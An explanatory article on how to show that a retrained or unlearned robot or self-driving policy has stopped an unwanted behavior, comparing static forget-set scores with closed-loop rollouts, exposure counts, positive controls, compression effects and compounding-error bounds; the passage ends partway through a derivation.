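# Closed-loop rollouts and static test sets as evidence that a robot or self-driving car has stopped a behavior

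## What does it mean to certify that a robot or car no longer does something?

Learned models increasingly control robots and self-driving cars, and they can acquire behavior that nobody wanted, such as driving past a stopped school bus or closing a gripper on empty air. Engineers then retrain the model or edit its weights, the numbers that training sets, and someone has to show that the unwanted behavior (the "target behavior") is gone. Certifying this means stating exactly what no longer happens and under which conditions, and giving evidence strong enough to support that claim. People mean quite different things by "gone", and a test that can settle the question for one meaning may be nearly useless for another.

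### The models

A policy is the model that turns sensor readings, and sometimes an instruction, into actions. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that this output distinguishes a VLA from an ordinary vision-language model. Most VLAs are built from a vision-language model already trained on web images and text. At each step, a VLA receives images, the instruction and usually the robot's own state, such as its joint positions, and commonly returns a short chunk of future actions (Kadam and Parsa, *Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026). Most VLAs keep no record of earlier inputs.

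Self-driving software traditionally uses separate modules to detect objects, predict where they will go, and plan what the car does. Stanley, the car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, had about thirty modules (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020, *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*). An end-to-end driving model replaces these modules with a single learned system that turns sensor input into steering commands or a planned path. Many current versions keep some internal structure, such as a map of occupied space, but training tunes all of it toward the final driving plan. Faults are harder to locate in an end-to-end model, because an engineer can often trace a modular car's mistake to, say, a missed detection, while a network with few intermediate outputs may have nothing comparable to inspect. So evidence that the model has stopped a behavior comes mostly from what it does in tests.

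### One car, three tests

Suppose a car sometimes drove past stopped school buses under its old policy. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. Engineers have retrained the policy and want to know whether the car still drives past stopped buses.

They can begin with an open-loop test, also called a static test. It feeds the policy the camera frames, speed and route from each moment of an earlier drive and records the action the policy plans. A scorer then compares the plan with what the recorded driver did, or checks whether the planned path runs past the bus. The policy's output doesn't change its next input. If it plans to roll on at 30 km/h, the next frame still comes from the recorded car, which was braking. Such tests are inexpensive and repeatable, and they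 use real images. The inputs often come from the forget set, the recorded examples of the target behavior that engineers used to remove it.

In a closed-loop rollout, the policy's actions determine its later inputs. A simulator renders the street, the policy brakes or fails to brake, and the simulator moves the car accordingly and renders the next frame from its new position. The rollout produces a whole trajectory, which records the car's position and speed at every moment, along with the state of the bus's lights and stop arm. Suppose the car brakes late and stops with its nose level with the bus's rear wheels. The policy must now act on a view that few human drivers ever recorded. The difference between the situations in the recorded data and those the policy brings about itself is called state distribution shift. It can lead to compounding error, in which a small mistake takes the car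 somewhere unfamiliar and the policy makes further mistakes there. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists recovery, interaction and compounding errors among the things that replaying a log cannot establish.

A real-world trial is a closed-loop test with a physical car and an actual bus, on a test track or in traffic. The policy receives live sensor data, and the record includes onboard logs, video and outside reports such as police citations. The sim-to-real gap, the difference between what a policy does in simulation and what it does in the matching real situation, is therefore not a concern. But collecting bus encounters takes a long time, and no one can exactly repeat an encounter, such as a child stepping off a curb, to test a second policy. Guan and colleagues therefore list controlled comparison among the things that real-world testing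 cannot provide by itself.

### Writing the behavior down

Each of these tests needs a rule that takes the record and returns yes or no. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines a safety property as the condition that a certain bad event does not happen in a trajectory. A single trajectory in which the event happens refutes the property.

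A single frame and its planned action are enough to identify some behaviors. For example, a robot is closing its gripper on nothing if the image shows nothing between its fingers and the plan contains a command to close them. Similarly, a car is passing a signalling bus if the frame shows the bus ahead and the planned path runs past it.

Other behaviors exist only over a stretch of time. For example, a car stops correctly for a bus with flashing lights, waits four seconds, then moves off while the lights are still flashing. Waymo, the robotaxi company, recalled its software over this fault, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A single frame can't establish the fault, because the car looks correct during the wait, and when it pulls away, the bus driver may have waved it on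 a moment earlier.

Traffic law already deals with this. Under the Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code*, a driver approaching a school bus that is operating its visual signal must stop before reaching it, and may not proceed until the bus moves again, the bus driver signals to proceed, or the visual signal goes off. That is close to a formula in temporal logic, a notation that adds words like "always", "eventually" and "until" to the usual "and", "or" and "not". The second half of the rule comes out roughly as follows:

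> Whenever the car has stopped for a signalling bus, it stays stopped until the bus moves, the driver waves it on, or the signal turns off.

Under the standard definition of "until", which *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) sets out, the second event has to happen eventually. If a simulated run ends after thirty seconds with the bus still loading, it therefore violates the formula, even though the car did nothing wrong. To avoid this, the tester has to add "or the car stays put to the end of the run".

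The result also depends on how the behavior is defined. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo, counts four kinds of passing as the behavior under investigation, including passing a bus that is only preparing to load, such as one whose stop arm has begun to extend. The Texas duty to stop begins with the visual signal and exempts a driver whose roadway is separate from the bus's, an exemption that NHTSA's wording lacks. Two careful testers could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same drive, so the claim that "the car no longer passes school buses" isn't testable without a definition of passing.

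A yes/no verdict also discards information about how close the system came to failing. When a formula rests on measured quantities such as distance, the tester can recover some of this by computing what Corso and colleagues call its robustness, a number that is large when the trajectory stays far from a violation, small when it comes close, and negative when it violates the condition. A car that stops ten centimeters short of the line passes just as one that stops three meters short does, but its robustness is lower, and even two hundred such narrow passes would be little reassurance.

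### Three claims of different strength

Once the condition is defined, the weakest claim is that the behavior did not occur on the tested inputs. The retrained policy violated the condition in none of the 500 bus scenes, recorded or simulated. If the scoring is right, the claim is true, but only for those 500 scenes. Testers can make the set harder with adversarial scene search, which automatically looks for scenes in which the policy shows the target behavior. If the search finds none, the claim still covers only the scenes it tried.

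A stronger claim puts a ceiling on the rate: in a stated operating domain, the behavior occurs on fewer than a proportion p of occasions, with a stated confidence that depends on the number of trials. The operating domain is the set of places, conditions and tasks for which someone makes the claim. For cars it covers things like geography, time of day and road type. Corso and colleagues write the quantity as

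P(fail) = E[ 1{ f(x) ∉ ψ } ]

Here x is a sequence of things the environment might do (a child runs, the sun glares, another car cuts in), f(x) is the trajectory that results, and ψ is the condition. The bracket equals 1 when the trajectory violates the condition and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of runs that fail. That average depends on how often each x occurs. If a tester samples only buses on straight roads at noon, the result bounds the failure rate only for those conditions, even with thousands of runs.

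The strongest claim is that the behavior cannot occur. Sampling does not establish this, because when a system's internals are too complex to reason about, complete coverage may take a prohibitively large or even infinite number of samples. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) write in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* that "empirical safety is not a certificate". A claim of impossibility needs either a proof or a hard constraint on actions.

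A proof in this setting means formal verification. The verifier takes a region of possible inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and determines whether any input in the region produces a forbidden output. If none does, the proof holds for the whole region, including inputs no tester would have thought of. Existing verifiers can only handle networks far smaller than any modern VLA, so Corsi and colleagues split the policy in two. A large model handles images and language and passes a short numerical summary to a small safety module, two layers of 32 units each, which picks the final action. The verifier then checks the small module against every summary the large model could send, including mistaken ones. Where it cannot certify the module, a runtime check replaces unsafe actions. The combination produced no safety violations in three simulated domains.

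This is probably the closest a VLA-based robot has come to "cannot", but it still isn't enough for the school bus. The guarantee is probabilistic, since it allows a small fraction of the certified region to be unsafe. It also covers only conditions that can be expressed in simple readings, such as laser-measured distances or the robot's position. Those readings are enough to express "Do not drive into an obstacle", but "Do not pass a bus whose stop arm is out" also requires a component that recognizes the stop arm, which would most likely be another large vision network.

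The hard constraint is usually a safety filter, or shield, which is software between the policy and the motors that replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one close to it. *VLSA* (2025) contrasts this with penalties during training, which treat safety as a soft objective to weigh against others. A filter is limited by the information it receives. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), a vision-language model names the hazard and a detector then locates it for the filter, so a hazard the detector misses will not trigger the filter.

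Certifying a car that has a filter also doesn't certify the policy inside it, which may still propose passing every bus. The difference matters to an engineer who wants to use the same policy in another vehicle without the filter, though not to the children at the stop. Corrections also have side effects. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes how a corrected action can move a robot into states that its training demonstrations never covered, where the policy's output becomes unreliable. Guan and colleagues found that most public work on end-to-end driving models reports empirical improvements without a formal guarantee.

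### Reduced, suppressed or absent

Retraining can leave a behavior reduced, suppressed but recoverable, or absent. If it is reduced, a car that passed one bus in ten might now pass one in a thousand. If it is suppressed, the car passes no buses in ordinary use, but the capacity remains in the weights, and an odd scene, a reworded instruction or further training can bring it back. If it is absent, nothing in the operating domain produces it and no modest change to the policy restores it. A short test will often fail to distinguish these outcomes. For example, a policy that passes one bus in a thousand gets through a hundred encounters without a violation about nine times in ten.

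When further training stops a behavior, there is some reason to suspect by default that the behavior has been suppressed rather than removed. Car makers call the refinement of an already trained driving policy post-training. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes much of it as a search among policies close to the original, often with a penalty for straying from a reference version. This is meant to preserve the policy's driving skill, but it may also preserve whatever produced the unwanted behavior. That remains a suspicion, though Waymo's recall makes it a bit more concrete. The feature behind the early departures had been in the software all along and caused them only after an update to something else. The case shows that part of what causes a behavior can be present while every drive looks clean, although it doesn't show a removed behavior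 returning, since no one had trained this one out beforehand.

Recoverability also needs its own tests, because even a proof that the current weights never produce the behavior would not apply to the weights after the next update.

### Exposure and positive control

A count of violations should be divided by exposure, the number of times the target behavior could have occurred. Miles driven can't replace exposure, because a fleet that drives a million miles in July, when schools are closed, will pass very few stopped school buses whatever its driving policy. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of times each vehicle had "encountered a stopped school bus", which is the exposure count for passing one.

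The condition determines what counts as an exposure. A car can move off too early only if it has first stopped for a bus that is still signalling, so a car that drives straight past counts as an exposure for failing to stop but not for moving off too early. Retraining can also change how often exposures occur. If retraining makes a robot arm so hesitant that it rarely reaches for anything, the arm will rarely close its gripper on nothing, and its failures per hour will drop, though its failures per attempted grasp may not have changed.

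A clean count also means little unless the tests could have caught the behavior. Laboratories check this with a positive control, a sample known to contain what they are testing for. Here the control is the old policy, run through the same scenes and scored by the same rule. If the new policy passes the stopped school bus in none of 200 simulated scenes and the old one passed it in 60, the tests can detect the behavior and the retraining has changed something. If the old policy also passed it in none, the clean result is uninformative. Perhaps the simulator draws the stop arm too faintly, the scoring rule has a bug, or the scenes lack whatever used to trigger the behavior.

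Even a good control confirms only that the tests catch the old policy's way of failing. A retrained policy may fail in scenes that the old one handled correctly, and the control doesn't establish that the tests would catch those failures.

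## Do static forget-set scores show that an edited robot has stopped the behavior?

A forget-set score is the result of an open-loop test on the recordings that engineers used to remove the behavior. A good score shows that the policy no longer reproduces the recorded actions. It doesn't show what the policy does instead, or whether the behavior still occurs when the robot runs on its own. The scores come from research on image and language models, where people often care about a single output, but with a robot they care about the result of a long series of outputs.

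### Gradient ascent and its scores

Machine unlearning means removing something from a trained model without training it again from scratch. The simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training changes the weights θ in small steps that lower a loss L, which measures how badly the policy predicts the recorded actions. Gradient ascent takes the forget set and steps the other way:

> Ordinary training: θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)
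>
> Gradient ascent: θ ← θ + η ∇L_forget(θ)

Here ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η is the step size. After enough steps, the policy predicts the forget-set actions badly. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, point out that this objective doesn't specify how much to remove, so the method can remove too much and damage the rest of the policy. Many unlearning methods therefore add a term that keeps the loss low on a retain set of recordings of behavior the policy should keep.

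The usual scores reuse the same loss. OpenVLA, an open VLA with seven billion parameters, writes each action as a short string of tokens, where a token stands for a small range of values of one part of the movement. For a model like this, two quantities can be computed on any set of recordings D:

> CE(D) = the average of −log p(recorded token) over all recorded tokens in D
>
> Acc(D) = the share of recorded tokens that the policy also ranks as most likely

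The two forget-set scores follow from them:

> Forget loss = CE of the new policy on the forget set
>
> Forget accuracy drop = Acc of the old policy − Acc of the new policy, both on the forget set

Higher is better for both scores. Suppose a driving policy of this kind was recorded passing a stopped school bus at 30 km/h, and it gave the token for that speed a probability of 0.95, for a loss of about 0.05. After gradient ascent, the probability is 0.01, the loss is 4.6, and the token no longer counts as correct. Both scores are the same whether the other 0.99 went to "stop" or to "60 km/h".

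### VLA-Forget

*VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, 2026) adapts unlearning to VLAs. It is based on the idea that an unwanted behavior, such as grasping the red cup when told to pick the blue one, may depend jointly on the image encoder, the part that translates image features for the language model, and the language model itself. The method picks the layers in each part that most affect the forget set, then edits them in three stages through small add-on weight matrices called LoRA adapters. Training raises the loss on the forget set, keeps it low on the retain set, and pushes the policy's forget-set outputs away from the old ones.

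They tested it on two VLAs, OpenVLA and π0-FAST. The data were slices of Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of recorded real-robot trajectories, and PushT, a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. In PushT they added a written instruction to each example and put 30% of the examples in the forget set. They reported six metrics. The four static ones are the two forget-set scores and their counterparts on the retain set. The other two are the task success rate and the safety violation rate, which is the share of episodes in which the policy does something disallowed, such as moving toward the wrong object. In the OpenVLA results on Open X-Embodiment below, the losses are evidently rescaled, since a raw loss of 93 per token would be implausibly high.

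| Method | Forget loss (higher is better) | Forget accuracy drop (higher is better) | Retain score (higher is better) | Retain accuracy drop (lower is better) | Task success, % | Violations, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 78 | 0.70 | 83 | 0.28 | 68 | 17 |
| SalUn | 89 | 0.76 | 88 | 0.26 | 71 | 12 |
| Gradient ascent | 93 | 0.89 | 60 | 0.45 | 40 | 5 |
| NPO | 90 | 0.83 | 88 | 0.23 | 74 | 8 |
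| VLA-Forget | 93 | 0.88 | 91 | 0.21 | 78 | 5 |

SSD weakens the weights that matter most to the forget data, SalUn updates only such weights, and NPO is a preference-based alternative to gradient ascent. Gradient ascent looks best on the two forget-set columns alone, where it ties for the best loss and has the largest accuracy drop, but its task success is 40%, against 78% for VLA-Forget. The gap is wider on PushT, where gradient ascent scores 94 and 0.91 on forgetting but has a task success of 22%.

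The forget-set scores provide some evidence here, because a higher forget loss went with fewer violations across the five methods. The same was true within VLA-Forget, where raising the step size a hundredfold lifted the forget loss from 87 to 96 and cut violations from 11% to 3%. Task success also fell, from 80% to 62%, but violations fell proportionally much more, so lost competence probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

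But the results tables have no row for the unedited policy, so they lack a positive control for violations. The accuracy drop provides a control of sorts, because accuracy could fall by 0.89 only if the unedited policy got at least 89% of the forget-set tokens right. The violation rate has no such baseline, so the tables don't show how far it fell.

It is also unclear what the last two columns measure. Ranjan and Polyzou define rollouts over "LIBERO, Open X-Embodiment evaluation slices, or contradiction probes". LIBERO is a simulated benchmark, where a policy can act and see the result. The contradiction probes are instructions that conflict with the scene. Open X-Embodiment consists of recordings, where a policy's actions don't change what it sees next. "Success" on such a slice may mean that the predicted actions were close enough to the recorded ones, or that the policy ran in a simulator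 set up to resemble the recorded scenes. In the first case, 93 and 40 are both static, open-loop scores. The paper describes the metric as closed-loop, which fits PushT and LIBERO better than it fits the recordings.

Ranjan and Polyzou call their method approximate, do not guarantee erasure, and say that unwanted behavior may remain when the target is spread widely through the model. They add that benchmark tasks may miss longer failures, compounding control errors, and unusual cases that come up on real robots. They also leave open whether the method removes the underlying knowledge or mainly suppresses its expression.

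### Counting the behavior in rollouts

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, chose a behavior that a tester can count while the robot is acting. In what they call state hallucination, the policy carries on as if the robot had achieved something it hasn't. They distinguish three kinds:

- In a grasp hallucination, the gripper closes in free space without touching the object.
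- In a transport hallucination, the closed gripper travels toward the destination without the object.
- In a place hallucination, the gripper opens at the destination with nothing in it.

A grasp that touches the object but slips doesn't count as a hallucination. In simulation, the labels come from the true positions of the robot and the object, so they don't depend on the policy's predictions.

Their method, SOUL, uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the policy's internal activity into thousands of features. They identify features that are unusually active in failed runs with hallucinations, and others that are active in clean successes. Training then suppresses the top five failure features and strengthens the top five success features. For comparison, they applied gradient ascent to the recorded hallucination failures. They ran OpenVLA in LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO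 with visual disturbances, and the VLA π0.5 in RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchens.

| Policy | OpenVLA: runs with a hallucination | OpenVLA: task success | π0.5: runs with a hallucination | π0.5: task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.0% | 26.0% | 40.0% | 41.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 84.0% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 4.8% |
| SOUL | 44.0% | 58.0% | 22.9% | 54.3% |

Gradient ascent made the robot perform the unwanted behavior more often. A likely reason is that a failed run is mostly ordinary reaching movements, with one bad closing of the gripper. Raising the loss on the whole run also damages the reaching, and a robot that reaches badly will more often close its gripper on nothing.

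SOUL reduced the behavior, but OpenVLA still hallucinated in 44% of runs after the edit. The edit also did some harm, since on average 89% of the earlier task successes and hallucination-free events stayed that way and the rest got worse.

Lee and colleagues then ran 50 trials on a physical Franka arm across both models. On average, success without hallucination rose by 20 percentage points, and failures with hallucination fell by 22 points. Each model had about 25 trials, or about 12 per policy if the 50 include the unedited versions, so the true size of the improvement is quite uncertain.

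Together, the two papers at most suggest that gradient ascent gets excellent forget-set scores while making the behavior worse. Neither paper reports both forget-set loss and hallucinations for the same edited policy. Ranjan and Polyzou were removing wrong responses to instructions, while Lee and colleagues were removing a fault in carrying out a task. The models, data and training settings also differ.

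### The same edit, scored both ways

*TrajDeleter* (2024), a method for agents trained on fixed datasets, already reported an audit of the removal alongside the agent's average return over 100 test trajectories. But return measures overall performance, so an agent can score well while keeping the behavior that someone wanted removed.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to the comparison needed in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*. They recorded 130 demonstrations of a robot arm carrying a cup to a target. In 30 of them, the arm releases the cup at a displaced point and topples the target object. They trained policies on all 130, tried several ways to undo the effect of the 30, and compared the results with a policy retrained on the other 100. Each policy made 20 attempts from the same 20 starting cup positions, and scorers watched shuffled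 video without knowing which policy it showed.

With π0.5, the old policy swayed and knocked the target over in 17 of 20 attempts. After gradient ascent, it still did so in 9, and this was still its most common failure. With ACT, a smaller policy trained from scratch, the count fell from 14 to 10. An edit that Li and colleagues call redirect did much better. It trains the policy to take the action from the good demonstrations at the point where the bad ones branch off. The redirected policies succeeded in 17 and 18 of 20 attempts, and none of their failures came from swaying and knocking the target over.

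The static tests gave a very different ranking. One of them, a membership test, measures whether a policy fits the removed recordings more closely than similar recordings it never trained on. A score of 1.0 means the test separates the two perfectly, and ACT policies that had never trained on the 30 demonstrations averaged 0.64. On ACT, redirect scored 1.0, the same as the unedited policy, while gradient ascent reached 0.65 after 200 steps. By this test, gradient ascent had removed the demonstrations and redirect had removed nothing. On the robot, however, redirect had repaired the behavior and gradient ascent mostly hadn't. The membership test is meant to detect whether traces of someone's data remain, which is a privacy question. Gradient ascent's good score was also partly luck, since it did not recur on two other training runs with the same settings.

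Forget loss was no better at showing whether behavior had changed. On a third type of policy, gradient ascent closed 32 times as much of the gap in forget loss as ordinary fine-tuning did, but the policy's actions did not change at all. In simulated PushT, gradient ascent raised the forget loss by 40% to 78%, while task success changed by 1.6 points, which is within the noise. In a comparison of 14 methods on another simulated task, redirect was the only one that raised success on average. A method called EU-k had the best membership score of all but destroyed the policy.

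Static scores can also miss an improvement. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on the good demonstrations, it succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, up from 2. But its membership score stayed at 1.0, and its actions on recorded states moved only 4.6% of the way toward the retrained policy's. Li and colleagues conclude that "no offline metric predicted closed-loop manifestation".

This study's evidence from the real arm is also limited to one task, with 20 attempts per policy. The team tested the policies one after another, so some of the difference may come from changes in the setup between sessions. Whether the behavior appeared also depended on where the cup started. The unedited π0.5 policy succeeded from exactly two positions, so a tester who used only those two would have found nothing wrong with it.

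A higher loss on recordings of a behavior doesn't necessarily mean that the robot does it less. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) describes an experiment by users of LeRobot, an open robotics software library, in which a policy's loss on held-out demonstrations rose while its success in simulation improved. The same can presumably happen with an unwanted behavior. But in *WorldToken* (2026), a comparison of 50 policies in simulated kitchens, lower error on recorded actions generally went with higher success, though it didn't reliably rank policies that were close together. So a large change in a static score is some evidence that the policy has changed, but weak evidence about one particular behavior.

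Static tests need a positive control too. Pathak and Krishna trained simulated robots on corrections from several scripted users and then tried to remove one user's influence. In one of their two tasks, a membership test scored 0.49 to 0.51 for every policy, where 0.5 means the test found no trace of the user. Even the unedited policy that had learned from that user scored in this range. Their better measure was to run the robot, count how often it followed the user's habits, and subtract the figure for a robot trained without that user's corrections.

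That subtraction matters because a robot may show a behavior nobody taught it. In the simulated arm task, a robot that was never trained on the harmful user's data still put the object in the wrong place in 15% of episodes. That rate is the right target for removing one person's data, but it is far too high to support a claim that the behavior is gone. Even perfect removal of the data wouldn't support that claim.

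### Too broken to misbehave

Rollouts can also mislead, because a robot that has lost its skills loses most of its opportunities to misbehave. In the SOUL experiments, gradient ascent cut place hallucinations, in which the robot opens an empty gripper at the destination, to 0% on both models. But after gradient ascent the robot hardly ever reached the destination, so the 0% alone doesn't show that the edit succeeded.

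The remedy is to divide by exposure, which here means the number of runs that reached the placing stage. Lee and colleagues don't report that number, but it can be roughly estimated by adding the successful runs to the runs with a place hallucination, since both include a placement. This estimate leaves out runs in which the robot released the object in the wrong spot, and it counts a run twice if an empty placement came before a successful one. The published percentages fit 50 runs per policy for OpenVLA and 105 for π0.5.

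| Policy | Place hallucinations | Share of all runs | Runs that reached placing (estimate) | Share of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, original | 8 | 16% | 21 | 38% |
| OpenVLA, gradient ascent | 0 | 0% | 0 | undefined |
| OpenVLA, SOUL | 3 | 6% | 32 | 9% |
| π0.5, original | 2 | 2% | 46 | 4% |
| π0.5, gradient ascent | 0 | 0% | 5 | 0% |
| π0.5, SOUL | 0 | 0% | 57 | 0% |

For OpenVLA, the zero under gradient ascent is not evidence about placing. For π0.5, the behavior did not appear under either gradient ascent or SOUL, but the gradient ascent result is based on about 5 placements and the SOUL result on about 57. Even at the old policy's rate, five placements would show none of the behavior roughly four times in five.

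SOUL's gain seems to come mostly from the robot closing its gripper on empty space less often. After an empty grasp, the robot still heads for the destination almost as readily as before. Rates per run hide this because a transport hallucination can happen only after a failed grasp. With OpenVLA, SOUL reduced the runs with a grasp hallucination from 35 to 22 and the runs with a transport hallucination from 19 to 10. With π0.5, grasp hallucinations fell from 41 runs to 24 and transport hallucinations from 8 to 4. The ratio of transport to grasp hallucinations therefore changed little, from 54% to 45% for OpenVLA and from 20% to 17% for π0.5, though these counts omit slipped grasps, which can also lead to transport hallucinations.

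In *Behavior Uncloning*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026) edit policies that have learned several ways of doing a task, one of which is unwanted, such as handing over a knife blade-first. They count a run as a success only if the robot completes the task in an acceptable way, and they report the completion rate separately. With both numbers, a reader can tell whether the unwanted way has become rarer or the robot has just stopped completing the task.

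One of Wang and colleagues' side experiments shows why both are needed. A simulated four-legged robot could walk either of two routes, and the edit was supposed to make it use only one. The unedited robot always finished and took the unwanted route half the time. When the researchers left out the part of their method that protects existing skills, the unwanted route fell from 50% of runs to 26%, but the robot finished only 53% of its runs. It still took the unwanted route in about half of the runs it finished, so the edit hadn't shifted it toward the other route. With the full method, it finished 85% of runs and almost never took the unwanted route.

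The real-robot knife test gave more mixed results. In 20 attempts, the edited π0.5 policy completed 15 handovers, of which 12 were handle-first and three (20%) were blade-first.

This way of counting still misses violations in incomplete runs, which count in neither column. A robot that points the blade at someone and then drops the knife is recorded only as failing the task. Research on safety training for VLAs also scores violations during the run, whether or not the robot finishes. *ShieldVLA* (2026) counts a run as successful only if it reaches the goal with zero violations, and separately reports the total safety cost per episode. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) reports the size of the worst violation, measured by temporal-logic robustness.

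A good retain-set score can't replace these checks. In *Let It Be Simple* (2026), a policy that received no information about the arm's position matched recorded demonstrations about as accurately as the full policy, with errors between 0.93 and 1.03 times as large, but it failed when it controlled the arm. When the researchers restarted its failed runs from just before the grasp, the full policy succeeded in 94% of them and the policy without position information succeeded in 6%.

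### After compression

The policy that runs on the robot may differ from the one that was edited. Large models take a lot of memory, so engineers often quantize them, which means rounding each weight to one of a few allowed values. *ActQuant* (2026) used quantization to cut a version of OpenVLA from 14.3 GB to 2.7 GB. This rounding can undo unlearning. For example, if the allowed values are 0.1 apart, a weight that the edit moved from 0.31 to 0.33 rounds to 0.3, just as it would have without the edit.

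In language models, rounding the weights can restore much of the knowledge that unlearning appeared to remove. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that unlearning methods designed to protect the model's usefulness left an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge in place, and that rounding the weights to 4 bits, which allows 16 values, raised this to 83%. According to *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), this happens because unlearning spreads tiny changes over all the weights, and most of them are smaller than the rounding step. *QUAIL* (2026) found that with standard methods, more than 99.9% of weights rounded to the same 4-bit value before and after unlearning.

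Ranjan and Polyzou checked for the effect in OpenVLA. At full precision, VLA-Forget and gradient ascent both had a violation rate of 5%. After compression, gradient ascent's rate was twice VLA-Forget's, at 12% versus 6% with 8 bits and 16% versus 8% with 4 bits. Results typically vary by one to three points between training runs, so VLA-Forget's rise from 5% to 8% could be partly noise, but gradient ascent's rise from 5% to 16% almost certainly isn't.

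The forget-set score also became a poorer guide to violations. At 4 bits, gradient ascent had a higher forget loss than SalUn (80 against 78) but also more violations (16% against 10%). The comparison doesn't include task success after compression, so it is hard to tell why the violations returned. Rounding may have restored some of the old policy, including useful skills, as it did in the language models.

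Compression can also make a robot seem to have stopped a behavior only because it now fails at most tasks. When *ActQuant* applied plain rounding to about 2.6 bits per weight, average task success fell from 96.9% to 4.5%. A robot that fails this often will hand over very few knives, so a lack of blade-first handovers wouldn't show that it had unlearned that behavior. More careful rounding brought success back to 92.1%, so two compressed copies of the same policy can behave very differently even when they are almost the same size.

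A tester therefore needs to test the version that will run on the robot, with the same weights in the same numerical format. The tester also needs to compress the old policy, which serves as the positive control, in the same way and run it through the same scenes. Otherwise, the tester can't separate the effect of the edit from the effect of the rounding. *LoopQ* (2026) applies similar reasoning to compression itself by running compressed VLAs in closed loop and checking for failures beyond those of the original policy.

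## Why can a behavior absent from recorded data appear when the policy is in control?

A policy can avoid the target behavior on every recorded frame and still show it when it controls the car or robot. One reason is that a run has hundreds of steps, so a per-step rate too low to show up in a test set can still add up over a run. The bigger reason is that the policy's own actions can lead it into situations that the recordings, made with someone else in control, may not contain.

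### Small rates over long runs

Suppose a tester feeds the retrained policy 1,000 recorded frames and the target behavior appears in none of them. Assume for the moment that these frames are independent draws from exactly the situations the policy will meet when it drives, so there is no state distribution shift. Even then, by a standard calculation, the clean result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3% per frame, at 95% confidence. A run of 500 steps gives the policy 500 chances to go wrong. If those steps are independent too, the chance of at least one occurrence is

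> 1 − (1 − 0.003)^500 ≈ 0.78

So even though the behavior never occurred in the test, it could still occur in as many as 78% of runs. Lowering that upper bound to 1% would require a per-step upper bound of about 0.002%, and therefore about 150,000 independent frames with no occurrences.

Real frames aren't independent, which can raise or lower the figure. Neighboring video frames are nearly identical, so 1,000 frames from a handful of drives may carry only as much information as a few dozen independent ones, and the ceiling should be higher. But occurrences also cluster within a run. If the behavior lasts 50 steps once it starts, a per-step rate of 0.3% means about one episode in 33 runs. The 78% is only what the test can't rule out if frames are assumed independent, and the policy may do much better.

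### Leaving the recorded path

The simplest model of shift has two states. While the policy is on the recorded path, it never shows the target behavior. At each step there is a 1% chance that a small error, such as braking slightly late or reaching a centimeter too wide, takes it off the path for the rest of the run. Over 100 steps, the chance of leaving is

> 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

If half of the runs that leave the path then show the behavior, it occurs in about 32% of all runs. The static test measures a rate of zero, which is correct for the recorded states. Another million frames from the same path would make the tester more certain of that zero but would not change the 32%.

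*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) reports this effect in two video games. The policies were trained by imitation learning, which means they learned to copy an expert's recorded actions. In Super Mario, the policy often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the recordings never showed how to get free. In a racing game, a policy trained on a human's laps kept falling off the track. More recordings didn't help in either game, because they mostly repeated what was already in the training data.

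Unrealistic simulated images are probably not the main reason a driving model makes larger errors when it controls the car in simulation, at least close to the recorded path, where computer reconstructions of recorded scenes are most faithful. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three driving models on such reconstructions. The models predicted the recorded motion about as accurately as they did from the original images. When one of them, UniAD, controlled the car in the simulator, its errors grew much larger as it predicted further ahead.

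### What a per-step error rate guarantees

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the total loss from such errors can grow with the square of the length of the run. The argument requires a safe reference, which is a driver or policy that never shows the target behavior. Let T be the number of steps in a run, and let ε be the probability per step that the tested policy picks a different action from the reference, averaged over the states the reference visits.

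Until the two first differ, the tested policy has done exactly what the reference would have done, so it is still in a state that the reference would have reached. The first difference therefore always happens in familiar territory, where ε applies. Adding up the chances over all steps gives

> P(the policy ever departs from the reference) ≤ Tε

Since the reference never shows the target behavior, a run can show it only once the policy has departed from the reference. Tε is therefore also an upper bound on the share of runs with the behavior. With T = 500 and ε = 0.002%, the bound is 1%. The independent-frames calculation gave the same figure, but this bound holds regardless of how the errors cluster or what the policy does after departing. It requires the tester to count every departure from the reference, including harmless ones. In the two-state example, where ε is 1% and T is 100, the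 bound is 100% and therefore uninformative.

Total cost can grow faster. If each step costs at most 1, a policy that departs early may pay that cost at every remaining step, up to T of them. Multiplying by the chance of departing gives the bound

> J(policy) ≤ J(reference) + T²ε

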